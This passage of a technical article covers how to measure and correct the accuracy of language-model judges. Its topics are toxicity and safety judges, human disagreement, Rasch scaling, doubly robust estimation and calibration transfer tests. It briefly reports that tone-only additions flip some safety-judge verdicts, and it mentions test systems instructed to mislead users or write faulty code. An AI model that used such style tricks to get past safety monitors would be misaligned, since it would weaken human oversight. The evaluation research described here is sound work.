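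Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, tested three small models on 60 varieties of ten language groups. The models matched human labels only about 49 percent of the time, on scales with three or five levels. Their "dialectal consistency" scores of 92 to 98 percent are weak evidence of consistency, because the measure only compares a model's accuracy on the standard language with its accuracy on each dialect. A model that labels half of the sentences correctly in both gets 100 percent, even if it gets different sentences right in each. Most of the dialect sentences also came from machine translation or rule-based conversion, while the human labels were for the English originals, so some disagreement may be due to changes in meaning.

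More recent tests mostly concern safety judges, which decide whether a reply is harmful in a broader sense than toxicity. Polite instructions for committing a crime, for example, are unsafe but not toxic. Ai2's *PolygloToxicityPrompts* found that Perspective and Llama Guard scores correlate, but that Perspective is better at detecting explicit toxicity and Llama Guard is better at detecting subtly unsafe text.

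Agreement with people varies widely between these tests:

- *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that judges agreed with human raters on 62 to 71 percent of safety comparisons. For self-harm, every judge was below 60 percent.
- *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had people and a judge decide whether responses violated a given rule. The judge agreed with people 86.7 percent of the time (κ = 0.71), and people agreed with one another 88.9 percent of the time (κ = 0.76).
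- *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared a judge with native speakers on replies to attempts at getting around a model's safety training. On the choice between safe and unsafe, kappa was 0.84 for Hindi, 0.84 for Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi. It was lower on a finer scale.

These differences probably have more to do with the tasks than with progress in judging. It is often obvious whether a model has refused a dangerous request, but much less obvious which of two replies about self-harm is safer. The comparison in *EUDAIMONIA* also used only 90 responses. Even if its 270 pairwise comparisons had been independent, which they were not, they would be too few to rule out that the judge is about 10 points less consistent with people than people are with one another.

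Judges with high agreement on ordinary replies can still be sensitive to style. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added text that changed the tone but not the content to 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals. Eight judges rated each reply with and without the additions. Additions that only changed the tone reversed 2.1 percent of correct verdicts by GPT-4o-mini and 1.7 percent by Llama Guard 4, compared with at most 0.6 percent for the other language-model judges. When the same two judges rated identical text repeatedly, their verdicts varied in no more than 0.5 percent of cases. Additions that also made a new claim reversed about three times as many of their verdicts.

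GPT-4o-mini's worst error rate in this test fell roughly tenfold when it was given a stricter prompt to consider only the harmful content. An evaluator who changes the prompt therefore needs to check the judge again. All eight judges agreed on only 55.5 percent of the unmodified replies, but one of the eight was a simple keyword search. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini agreed on 94.2 percent.

*Know Thy Judge* (2025) also tests safety judges on outputs in different styles, and measures missed harm and false alarms separately. Measuring them separately is good practice because a change in style can increase one and reduce the other without affecting overall accuracy.

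### When one reply in a hundred is toxic

Suppose that 1 percent of a chat agent's replies are toxic and that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 95 percent. The judge then flags

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0095 + 0.0495 = 5.9 percent

of all replies, almost six times the true rate, and 84 percent of the flags are false alarms. If the developers halve the agent's toxicity, the judge's figure falls only to 5.45 percent. If toxicity stays the same but specificity rises to 96 percent, perhaps because the agent's tone has changed, the figure falls to 4.9 percent. The judge would show a bigger improvement in the second case, where nothing has improved.

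The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right toxicity rate if the evaluator knows the specificity exactly, but estimating the specificity at 94 percent instead of 95 would make the corrected rate negative.

The same arithmetic may explain part of what Welbl and colleagues found. The share of this judge's flags that are correct falls from 68 percent at a true toxicity rate of 10 percent to only 16 percent at a true rate of 1 percent. After successful detoxification, most of the remaining flags can therefore be false positives even if the judge's error rates don't change.

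Checking such a judge with a random sample takes many labels. With 200, the evaluator can expect to find two toxic replies and has a 13 percent chance of finding none. To estimate a true rate π with a 95 percent margin of error of r times π, the number of labels needed is about

n = 1.96² × (1 − π) / (r² × π)

For a rate of 1 percent with a margin of half a percentage point, r is 0.5 and n is about 1,520. Showing only that the rate is below some limit takes fewer labels. If people find no toxic replies among n, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so a limit of 1 percent takes about 300 labels and a limit of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

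The evaluator can save labels by sampling more heavily from replies with high scores, as Welbl and colleagues did. They drew 30 percent of their texts from the upper half of the score range, where few outputs of the detoxified models fell, and then weighted the ratings to compensate. With a judge that only flags or passes replies, the weighted estimate is

share flagged × toxic share of the labelled flagged replies + share unflagged × toxic share of the labelled unflagged replies

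Suppose people label 150 flagged and 150 unflagged replies and find 24 toxic ones, all of them flagged. The unweighted share is 24 out of 300, or 8 percent, which is far too high because flagged replies make up half the sample but only 5.9 percent of all replies. Weighting each group by its share of all replies gives 0.059 × 0.16 + 0.941 × 0 = 0.0094, or 0.94 percent.

If sensitivity and specificity both equal s, an even split between flagged and unflagged replies gives the lowest variance:

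4 × π(1 − π) × s(1 − s) / n

A random sample has a variance of π(1 − π)/n, so each label in the split sample can replace 1 / (4s(1 − s)) random ones. For s = 0.95 this is 5.3, so about 290 labels can replace 1,520. Correcting a random sample with the judge's scores helps much less, because the judge's R² is only 0.14 here. Even with PPI++, each random label would replace at most 1.17 uncorrected ones.

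However, the calculation is too optimistic about toxic replies that the judge misses. If people label 150 unflagged replies and find none toxic, up to 2 percent of unflagged replies could still be toxic. That is 1.9 percent of all replies, or twice as much toxicity as the judge caught. To limit possible missed toxicity to 0.5 percent of all replies, people would have to label about 565 unflagged replies and find none toxic. Even with this judge, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that they would find at least one toxic reply, and a single one would raise the limit to 0.8 percent. With the 150 flagged replies, this makes about 715 labels, a little under half the number needed for a random sample.

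## How far the anchor can be trusted

Most methods for correcting a judge treat each human label as correct, which assumes that people agree or have already resolved their disagreements. When several people label the same reply, evaluators usually take the majority vote.

Suppose the chat agent writes to a customer, "As I already explained, the form is on the first page. Most people manage to find it." Six of ten readers call the message toxic and four call it harmless. The majority vote labels it toxic, just as it would if all ten had agreed. Against that label, an automated judge that gives a 60 percent probability of toxicity is off by 40 points, while one that gives 100 percent gets a perfect score.

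The verdict also depends on who is on the panel. If 60 percent of all possible raters would call the reply toxic, the majority of a three-person panel will call it toxic only 65 percent of the time. Even ten ratings give only a very rough estimate of the true share, since a 6–4 split is compatible with anything from about 31 to 83 percent.

The split may have arisen because the four read carelessly, have a higher threshold for condescension, or found both answers reasonable but could select only one on the form. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and recording only the majority vote discards the evidence that a remedy is needed.

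### When more than one rating is correct

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which a rater can reasonably give more than one answer. One cause is missing context, such as whether the customer was joking with the agent. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls this kind of case "ambiguity" and uses "vagueness" for cases where the concept is poorly defined, as toxicity often is.

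Most labelling forms use forced choice, where the rater must pick one answer. The alternative is a response set, where the rater ticks every answer that could reasonably apply. The two are related by

share who accept "toxic" = share who choose "toxic" + β × share who choose "harmless"

where β is the proportion of people choosing "harmless" who would also have accepted "toxic". For the 6–4 reply, a β of 0 means that 60 percent accept "toxic", while a β of 0.75 means that 90 percent do. The forced-choice votes are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them doesn't help. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task tells raters what to do when several answers fit, for instance by adding a "maybe" option for such cases.

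Agreement on forced choices can be a poor guide to choosing a judge, because people and models may resolve the same doubt differently. Suppose people accept both "harmless" and "toxic" for a set of borderline replies but choose "harmless" when forced. Judge C also accepts both but chooses "toxic", and Judge D accepts only "harmless". On forced choices, D always agrees with people and C never does. But if the company blocks every reply that could reasonably count as toxic, C blocks all of these replies, as people would, and D lets them all through.

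Guerdan and colleagues tested how often such mistakes occur on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They asked each model for both kinds of rating, ten times per item. For the fluency of summaries, the estimated β ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models. They then picked the best judge by each common measure of agreement and compared how well it filtered content or estimated prevalence with how well the judge that was actually best did. In the final version, with nine commercial models, they report that judges picked using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31 percent worse than those picked using response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, the best toxicity judge, Mistral Small, ranked seventh when judges were compared against forced-choice labels.

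The 31 percent is a worst case that depends on an assumption about people. The existing data sets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated human response sets. They varied β for people over the range they had measured in models, and kept it the same for every item in a task. No one has yet measured whether real people are as inconsistent as the models in resolving doubt.

The remedy needs fairly little data. When the researchers used simulated response sets for only 100 items to estimate how people resolve doubt, they chose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. If only forced choices are available, they recommend comparing the distribution of the judge's answers with that of the human votes. One such measure worked nearly as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

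### Ratings from an unrepresentative group

Carefully collected ratings can still come from the wrong people. Crowdworkers tend to be younger and more educated than the general population, and some skip the most offensive material. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, estimate what a target population would say from the ratings of such a group. They also use simulated raters, which are language models prompted to rate as a person of a given age, gender or education would. These "persona" ratings are one input to a model that predicts human ratings. The estimate is

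average predicted rating in the target population + weighted average of (actual − predicted) among the raters

The weights make up for kinds of people and content that are too rare in the ratings.

Suppose 70 percent of the chat agent's customers are over 50, but only 30 percent of the raters are. Older people mark 20 percent of replies as toxic and younger people 10 percent, so the raters' average is 13 percent, while the customers' would be 17. The prediction model gives 15 percent for older people and 10 for younger ones, which comes to 13.5 percent for the customers. The older raters' actual rate is 5 points above the prediction, and each of their ratings gets a weight of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. The correction is 0.3 × 2.33 × 5 = 3.5 points, and adding it to 13.5 gives an estimate of 17 percent.

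The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the weights or the predictions are correct. Correct weights make the second term cancel any error in the predictions, while the differences in that term average out to zero when the predictions are correct, whatever the weights are. If both are wrong, the error in the estimate depends on the product of the error in the weights and the error in the predictions. In the example, an evaluator who gave every rating a weight of 1 would get 15 percent, which is 2 points too low. Halving both errors would reduce this to half a point. For valid confidence intervals, the product of the two errors has to shrink faster than 1/√n as the target sample of n outputs grows.

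People with the same recorded characteristics must also rate the same content alike, on average, in both populations. Neither part can correct the estimate if they don't. For example, if older crowdworkers are used to rude messages and older customers are not, weighting by age leaves the estimate too low. The raters must include some people from every relevant group, because weighting can't make up for a missing group.

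Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on two sets of real conversations, PRISM and DICES. DICES has human safety ratings, while for PRISM, ratings from GPT-5 stood in for human ones. Averaged over many degrees of sampling bias, the method's 95 percent intervals contained the true average 100 percent of the time on the simulated data, 93 percent on PRISM and 86 percent on DICES. For PPI++, which assumes a random sample, the figures were 3, 0 and 1 percent. The improvement is very large, but coverage still fell short of 95 percent on DICES, the only data set with human ratings. In the main tests, the researchers made the persona ratings by adding error to the reference ratings, typically leaving a correlation of 0.6 between the two. Real persona ratings on DICES had lower correlations with human ratings, such as 0.43 for GPT-5, though several models gave similar coverage.

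### Separating the comment from the rater

Two raters of the same age and education can have very different thresholds. Psychometricians have long dealt with this problem in exams, where some markers are stricter than others. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied their solution to 50,070 social media comments rated by 11,143 American crowdworkers. This project, Measuring Hate Speech, replaced the usual yes/no label with ten questions, on matters ranging from disrespect and insults to violence and genocide. A Rasch model then combines the answers into one continuous score per comment:

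log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that a rater gives answer k, and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next less hateful answer. θ is the hatefulness of the comment, and δ is the difficulty of the question, which is high for calls for genocide because few comments count as such. τₖ is the extra step needed to reach answer k, and α is the rater's severity. A rater with a high α needs a more hateful comment before giving a hateful answer.

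Take a yes/no question with δ and τ both 0, and two raters, Anna with an α of −1 and Ben with an α of +1. The model gives these chances that each will answer yes:

| Comment | θ | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| Moderate | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Severe | 2 | 95% | 73% |

If Anna rates only mild comments and Ben only severe ones, both say yes 73 percent of the time, and the two kinds of comment look equally hateful in the raw labels. On any comment they both rate, Anna's odds of saying yes are e² ≈ 7.4 times Ben's, so shared comments reveal the difference between the two raters. For this reason, each crowdworker rated six comments from a shared reference set along with 20 others.

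Under this model, Anna and Ben are expected to disagree, but each must be consistent, so Kennedy and colleagues removed raters whose answers fitted the model poorly. The resulting scores had a reliability of 94 percent, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. Jigsaw's toxicity score correlated with this scale at 0.66, compared with 0.84 for a language model trained on the project's own data. Part of the difference is expected because toxicity and hate speech are different concepts.

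A Rasch scale still can't show whether the raters as a whole are too strict or too lenient. Adding 1 to every θ and every α leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the ratings fix the order of the comments and the distances between them, but not the zero point. An evaluator who wants to report the percentage of hateful comments has to base the threshold on something other than the ratings. The model also gives each rater a single severity, although a rater may be stricter about attacks on some groups than on others. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) allows for this by fitting a separate Rasch model for each of eight social groups.

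Models can be placed on the same scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer the project's ten questions, and all nine were less severe than the median human rater. But the models erred in opposite directions on different questions and target groups. They were especially ready to call a comment hate speech, and generally less ready than expected to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. All nine more readily rated a comment as hateful when it targeted Muslims, while most had a higher threshold when it targeted gay people. Subtracting the average gap from every score would not correct any of these errors.

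The order of the questions also affected the answers. Reversing it lowered the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would move up to a more hateful answer by a factor of 1.84, which would turn a 50 percent chance into 35 percent. The effect was significant only for the four least capable models.

### Agreement among models as the anchor

On the question about violence, the nine models agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, where 1 is perfect), even though their answers showed that the five response options did not work as an ordered scale. High agreement among models therefore doesn't guarantee a sound measurement. Some evaluators nevertheless treat such agreement as evidence that scores are correct, and some training studies use a panel of strong models as their reference.

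*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 42 judges, 15 of them base models and 27 trained or adapted variants. Its most informative data set has 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five of the judges each rated every answer independently. The table gives the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

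| What they rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

On task quality, which has requirements that a rater can verify, the judges agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another. On the other two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, the judges' agreement with people was only 58 and 66 percent of the agreement among people. An evaluator who looked only at the first column would have missed this gap, because the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did.

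A judge correlates better with the average of three people's ratings than with one person's, because the average is less noisy. For task quality, averaging alone raises the judges' correlation from 0.42 to 0.52, above the 0.47 between two people. To make the comparison fair, Mukherjee and colleagues set one person aside and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two. They express each correlation r as an angle whose cosine is |r|, so 90 degrees means no correlation. For linguistic acceptability, the average judge was at 75.4 degrees and the average person at 64.4.

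Averaging several judges helps up to a point. Five judges together reached 67.6 degrees, and extrapolation suggests that an unlimited number of similar judges would lower this only to 66.5. For hallucinations, the limit is 64.6 degrees, compared with 63.8 for a person. The researchers correctly conclude that no panel of these judges would match the human standard on the subjective criteria. But the margins are small and the standard is a single person, so a large panel is nearly as useful as one extra human rater.

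However, the panel is a poor substitute for several people. If two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.36, the average of five people should have a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of two others. The five judges' angle of 67.6 degrees corresponds to a correlation of only 0.38, because the judges share many of their errors.

On a second data set, of health advice in three languages, the average correlation was 0.18 between two judges and 0.09 between a judge and the human ratings. These figures are harder to interpret because the data set doesn't identify individual raters, so it's impossible to tell how much of the low correlation comes from noise in the human ratings.

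Mukherjee and colleagues also tried to correct two judges' scores on this data set by rescaling them on each criterion with a straight line fitted to human-rated items. With fewer than about 40 items, the result was unreliable, and the 95 percent interval for the correlation with human ratings on other items included zero. This is because a small sample gives a noisy estimate of a weak correlation. If a judge's true correlation with human ratings is 0.13, an estimate from 40 items has a standard error of about 0.16, so the fitted line will slope the wrong way about one time in five.

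Forty items is therefore not a general minimum. The essay judges in Sunkavalli's study had correlations of around 0.5, and 30 items would almost always give the right slope for them. Rescaling a weaker judge takes more human ratings and brings less benefit. Showing one model a few human-rated examples in its prompt worked better than rescaling, but its correlation still reached only 0.18.

### One true value or a distribution of judgements

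The gap between the judge's score and the truth can vary greatly depending on what the anchor is supposed to measure. Suppose that of 100 replies, everyone calls ten toxic, nobody calls 70 toxic, and six in ten people call each of the remaining 20 toxic. The judge flags the ten clear cases and half of the disputed ones, so its toxicity rate is 20 percent.

| What the evaluator counts | Anchor (%) | Judge–truth gap (points) |
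|---|---|---|
| Replies that most people call toxic | 30 | −10 |
| Average share of people who say "toxic" | 22 | −2 |
| Replies that at least 80 percent call toxic | 10 | +10 |

On one view, each reply has a single true value, and ratings are imperfect attempts to find it. This is plainly right for some questions, such as whether the agent quoted the correct refund deadline. It also fits some disagreements about toxicity, because raters do make careless mistakes. DICES excluded 19 of its 123 raters for failing attention checks. On this view, the gap between the anchor and the truth is labelling error. The evaluator should try to reduce it with better instructions and more raters, and report the labellers' estimated error rates together with the gap between the judge and the truth. However, adding raters will not correct a prejudice that most of them share.

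On the other view, toxicity and quality consist of how people respond, so the 6–4 split is the correct answer. This view fits cases where informed people still disagree, and it suits a company that wants to know how its customers will react. Any gap between the anchor and the truth then comes from which people were sampled and how many. The evaluator should name the population, report the spread of opinion as well as the average, and give the gap separately for groups that may differ. The average alone can hide serious harm. If a reply insults a group that makes up 5 percent of customers, and only they call it toxic, its average toxicity score is just 5 percent.

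The choice also affects which correction is possible. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses sensitivity and specificity, which require every reply to be either toxic or harmless, so it has no obvious meaning for a reply on which raters split 6–4. Prediction-powered inference still works, because one randomly chosen person's rating equals, on average, the share of people who would say "toxic". An evaluator who can collect only 200 ratings and wants only the average should get one rating for each of 200 replies instead of ten for each of 20. Measuring how much people disagree about a reply requires several ratings of it.

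The two views differ on whether raters would still disagree if they all had the full context and the same clear instructions. An evaluator can test this on the disputed replies by showing new raters the whole conversation and adding a "maybe" option. If the disagreement mostly disappears, it came from missing context or a badly designed form, and a single label is reasonable. If it persists, a majority vote discards real information. The Rasch model is a compromise that gives each comment one position on the scale and each rater a personal threshold.

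Raters who agree about everything in a reply may still need a policy to decide its label. A children's service might block anything that one person in ten finds toxic, while a debating forum might block only what a large majority finds toxic. The evaluator should set this rule before seeing the judge's scores, because in the example above the rule determines whether the judge appears too lenient, nearly accurate or too strict.

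## Transfer tests: does a calibration hold for a different system?

Suppose that 10 percent of a chat agent's replies are toxic both before and after retraining, but the agent learns to phrase toxic content politely, so a judge's sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If specificity stays at 0.9, the judge's flag rate falls from 18 to 14 percent. A Rogan–Gladen correction that still uses the old sensitivity gives a toxicity rate of 5 percent, and the evaluator would report that retraining had halved toxicity. If toxicity had doubled to 20 percent, the judge would have flagged 18 percent of replies, the same as before retraining, and the evaluator would have seen no change.

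An evaluator cannot detect the problem from the judge's verdicts alone. A flag rate of 14 percent is equally consistent with 5 percent toxicity at the old sensitivity and 10 percent at the new one. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general version of this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. If every output of a new system gets the same judge score, the unlabelled data look identical whether 25 or 75 percent of the outputs are good. Any method based on those data must give the same answer in both cases, and that answer will be at least 25 points off in one of them. An evaluator therefore needs either fresh labels from the new system or a good reason to assume that the judge's errors have stayed the same.

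### Isotonic calibration

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe a way to reuse an old calibration and check it with a few fresh labels. They first use isotonic calibration to fit a curve from judge scores to reference scores. Take five labelled replies, sorted by judge score:

| Judge score | 20 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness according to people | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
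| Calibrated score | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The human scores for the second and third replies are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average. It repeats this step until no value is lower than the one before it. The average over the labelled replies stays at 0.46. The curve is flat beyond the labelled range, so a reply with a judge score of 98 would also get 0.8.

Because length can bias a judge, Landesberg and Narayan recommend fitting a smooth curve to score and length together before the isotonic step. In their main experiment, this raised the share of system pairs ranked correctly from 91.8 to 94.4 percent.

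### The transport test

The residual of a reply is its reference score minus its calibrated judge score. Averaged over all of a system's replies, the residual is exactly the error of the calibrated estimate:

true average − calibrated average = average residual

If the average residual is zero for a new system, the old curve gives the right average for it. To test this, the evaluator draws a random sample of the new system's replies, has people rate them, and runs a t-test on the residuals.

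Suppose the calibrated judge gives a new version of the chat agent an average helpfulness of 0.72. People rate 50 of its replies, and the residuals have a mean of −0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error is 0.20 / √50 = 0.028, so t is −2.1. This is just beyond the 5 percent threshold of 2.01, so the calibration fails. The best estimate of the agent's helpfulness becomes 0.66. An evaluator who tested four systems at once and divided the 5 percent by four, as Landesberg and Narayan did, would use a threshold of about 2.6, and the same calibration would pass.

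Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per system. The choice matters a great deal for small errors, as these calculations for a single system with the same standard deviation show:

| True error of the calibrated average | Chance of detection with 50 labels | Chance of detection with 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 41% | 94% |
| 0.10 | 93% | over 99% |

With 50 labels, a calibration that is off by 0.05 will pass more often than it fails.

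The test is even weaker when the property is rare. In the toxicity example, the old Rogan–Gladen correction is 5 points too low for the retrained agent. It counts each flagged reply as 1.125 toxic replies and each unflagged one as −0.125, so the residuals vary widely. The test would detect the error 13 percent of the time with 50 labels and 37 percent of the time with 200. It would need about 590 labels to detect the error 80 percent of the time.

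The same 200 labels would almost certainly reveal the problem if the evaluator checked sensitivity directly. About 20 of the labelled replies would be toxic. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 flags 15 or fewer of 20 toxic replies only 4 percent of the time, while a judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 does so 99 percent of the time. The average residual is the right check on whether a reported average is correct, but it can be a poor test for changes in the judge's behaviour.

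### Five systems and one calibration

Landesberg and Narayan tested their procedure on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five systems answered every prompt. The baseline was Llama 3.3 70B. Three others used the same model, one with a different random seed, one with an unusual system prompt, and one with an instruction to confuse and mislead the user. The fifth was the larger Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the reference scores.

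The 95 percent intervals calculated from raw judge scores never contained the true average. When the researchers calibrated the scores but treated the fitted curve as exact, the intervals contained it in only 15 to 52 percent of runs. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, uncertainty about the curve accounted for about 90 percent of the variance. The researchers then refitted the curve on each of 2,000 resampled data sets and added the average residual of the labelled responses to the estimate, which raised coverage to about 95 percent.

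These coverage figures leave out the deliberately unhelpful system, the only one of the four new systems for which the calibration failed the transport test. Its mean residual was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the calibrated judge greatly overstated the system's quality. The system still ranked last, so Landesberg and Narayan would report its rank but not its score. Adding the mean residual to the estimate, much as prediction-powered inference does, would correct the average but nothing else, so they prefer to recalibrate.

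An error of 0.31 is easy to detect. If the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.20, 50 labels would almost always have been enough. The experiment therefore shows that the test detects a system designed to be bad, but not how well it detects the error of a few points that an ordinary update might cause.

A more serious weakness is that the reference scores came from GPT-5, not people. The judge and the reference model came from the same company and had identical instructions, so they may well have shared some errors. Suppose GPT-5 and the calibrated judge both give a flattering chat agent 0.8, while people would give it 0.6. The mean residual is zero, so the calibration passes. In this experiment, passing means the cheap model can stand in for the expensive one. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they assume the reference is sound and treat the choice of reference as a separate question.

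The page for their software package, also called *Causal Judge Evaluation*, reports a run on 29,511 records from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, with labels from physicians. Two judges overstated the results by 24.5 and 13.0 percentage points, and both matched the physicians after calibration on about 1,400 labels. This answers part of the objection, since the judges were calibrated against human labels. But any calibration gives roughly the right average on the data it came from, so the result is weak evidence about whether the calibration transfers to another system.

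### When a calibration only repeats the old average

In a second experiment, Landesberg and Narayan used unit tests as an anchor that did not depend on a language model. GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that short Python programs were correct, and the tests then showed whether they were. The researchers calibrated the judge on programs written by GPT-4o, 87.4 percent of which passed.

The calibration held for GPT-4o when it was given two other prompts, with 87.2 and 87.4 percent of its programs passing. It failed for GPT-4o-mini (80.9 percent) and for a system told to write faulty code (56.0 percent). The mean residuals for these two systems were −6.5 and −28 points, so the calibrated judge had estimated their pass rates at about 87.4 and 84 percent. Its estimate for GPT-4o-mini was about the same as GPT-4o's actual pass rate.

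Landesberg and Narayan attribute the first failure to a model judging its own programs, and the second to a shortage of labelled programs with low scores. A simpler explanation could account for both. They report that the judge's discrimination on code was only 0.05. If a judge's scores contain almost no information, the calibration curve is nearly flat, and every system's estimate is roughly the baseline's average. Such a calibration passes for any system as good as the baseline and fails for the rest. Before giving much weight to a pass, an evaluator should therefore check that the new system's true average differs from the old one, or that the curve is reasonably steep.

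The researchers measured a milder form of this problem with pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. In the test data, the first response won 51 percent of the time. When it won only 30 percent of the pairs used for calibration, the isotonic estimate was 14 points too low, while the bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed below 1 point. An isotonic curve from an imperfect judge may therefore be wrong when the true rate changes, even if the judge's error rates stay fixed. When the calibration and test sets matched, isotonic calibration was more precise, with a typical error of 0.9 points compared with 3.2 for Rogan–Gladen, partly because it uses the judge's full score and not just a yes or no.

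### How one calibration reverses a comparison

An evaluator comparing two models can halve the number of labels by using one calibration for both, but this can reverse the ranking. In Fiedler's biology experiment, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Using Qwen's calibration for both models made Gemma appear 33 points less accurate than Qwen.

Fiedler explains such failures with the judge's discrimination, J, and with ΔJ, the difference in J between the two evaluated models. If θ is a model's true accuracy, the judge accepts a share

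θ × J + (1 − specificity)

of its answers. Write this for both models, subtract Qwen's share from Gemma's, and divide by Qwen's J, as the shared correction does:

corrected gap = true gap + (θ × ΔJ − Δspecificity) / J

Here θ is Gemma's accuracy, J is Qwen's, and both differences are Gemma's value minus Qwen's. If the judge treats the two models alike, the last term is zero and the correction works. Otherwise the term can be negative and larger than the true gap, which reverses the order. With Fiedler's figures for the judge Mistral Large it is

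(0.766 × (−0.289) + 0.047) / 0.382 = −0.46

which predicts that Gemma will appear about 41 points behind. The estimate of 33 differs because Fiedler measured the error rates on one third of the questions and compared the models on the rest. If specificity had been equal for both models, a ΔJ of just −0.024 would have been enough to hide Gemma's lead, and the actual value was twelve times as large.

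The derivation also shows that a shared correction cannot fix a comparison that ranks the systems in the wrong order. The correction divides the raw gap by J, which is between 0 and 1 for any imperfect judge that is better than chance, so the gap keeps its sign and grows, here from 12.7 to 12.7 / 0.38 = 33 points. The confidence interval widens by a similar factor, so a wrong conclusion that was statistically significant before the correction usually remains significant.

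Most of the error came from differences in sensitivity, the share of correct answers a judge accepts. Mistral Large accepted 99 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 percent of Gemma 3's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also accepted 75 percent of Gemma 3's correct answers, and its shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 21.8 points. Because two judges from different companies agreed so closely, the cause may lie in the answers. Fiedler removed the final answer letter and had the judges decide whether the remaining reasoning was accurate and sufficient, so a correct answer with thin reasoning would fail.

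Fiedler treats a confidence interval for ΔJ that excludes zero as a strong warning, but an interval that includes zero is only weak reassurance. On mathematics questions, for example, the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.25 to 0.02, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval 3.0 to 15.6) when the models were practically tied. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough ΔJ made the shared correction less accurate than the judge's raw verdicts.

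Measuring ΔJ precisely enough to justify sharing can take more labels than sharing saves. If J is 0.5, accuracy is 74 percent and the judge's specificity is the same for both models, a ΔJ of 0.05 shifts the comparison by about 7 percentage points. Fiedler's 430 labelled mathematics answers per model are enough to estimate ΔJ only to within about 0.13, and narrowing that margin to 0.05 would take roughly 3,100 answers per model. An evaluator could use the original 430 labels per model to compare the two models directly, without a judge, to within about 6 points.

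Calibrating each model separately removes the bias but may leave the comparison too imprecise. When each model had its own Rogan–Gladen correction, the interval for the biology comparison ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

### Testing the old curve or fitting a new one

An evaluator can use labels from the new system to test the old calibration or to fit a new one. Afrin and Shihab compared these uses in 1,176 transfers between eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summarisation and programming. Thirteen judges stated the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers fitted an adjustment on one kind of task, applied it to another, and counted the transfer as harmful if the adjustment increased the average squared error of the probabilities.

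The transfer tests covered two simple adjustments. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every probability by the same number, which makes an overconfident judge's probabilities less extreme. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a slope and adds an intercept. In the main set of 448 transfers, Platt scaling fitted on the old task did harm in 34 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for temperature scaling. The intercept probably explains much of the difference, because it reflects how often answers to the old task were correct.

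Fitting the temperature on 16 labels from the new task reduced harmful cases to 9 percent. This is clearly better than the transferred Platt adjustment, but the advantage over a transferred temperature is small compared with the uncertainty. The test sets had only 24 questions each.

Afrin and Shihab also derived a formal test that rejects an old adjustment only if its error exceeds a chosen limit with 95 percent confidence. With 1,024 labels from each task, the test detected 13 percent of the bad adjustments because it allows for a sampling error of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the limit is 0.10, the apparent error must exceed 0.43 before the test rejects an adjustment. A t-test needs far fewer labels because it estimates the variation from the data instead of assuming the worst case.

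They also examined a simpler warning sign, the difference in accuracy between the old task and the new one. Its correlation with the change in error after Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. A judge can be equally accurate on two tasks but give reliable probabilities on only one of them.

They advise using a small number of labels to make a new adjustment. This suits evaluators who have to label outputs from every new system anyway. Testing the old curve makes more sense when it was built from many labels and the new system has changed little, because if the curve passes, the evaluator keeps the precision of the old labels.

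### What an audit establishes and when it expires

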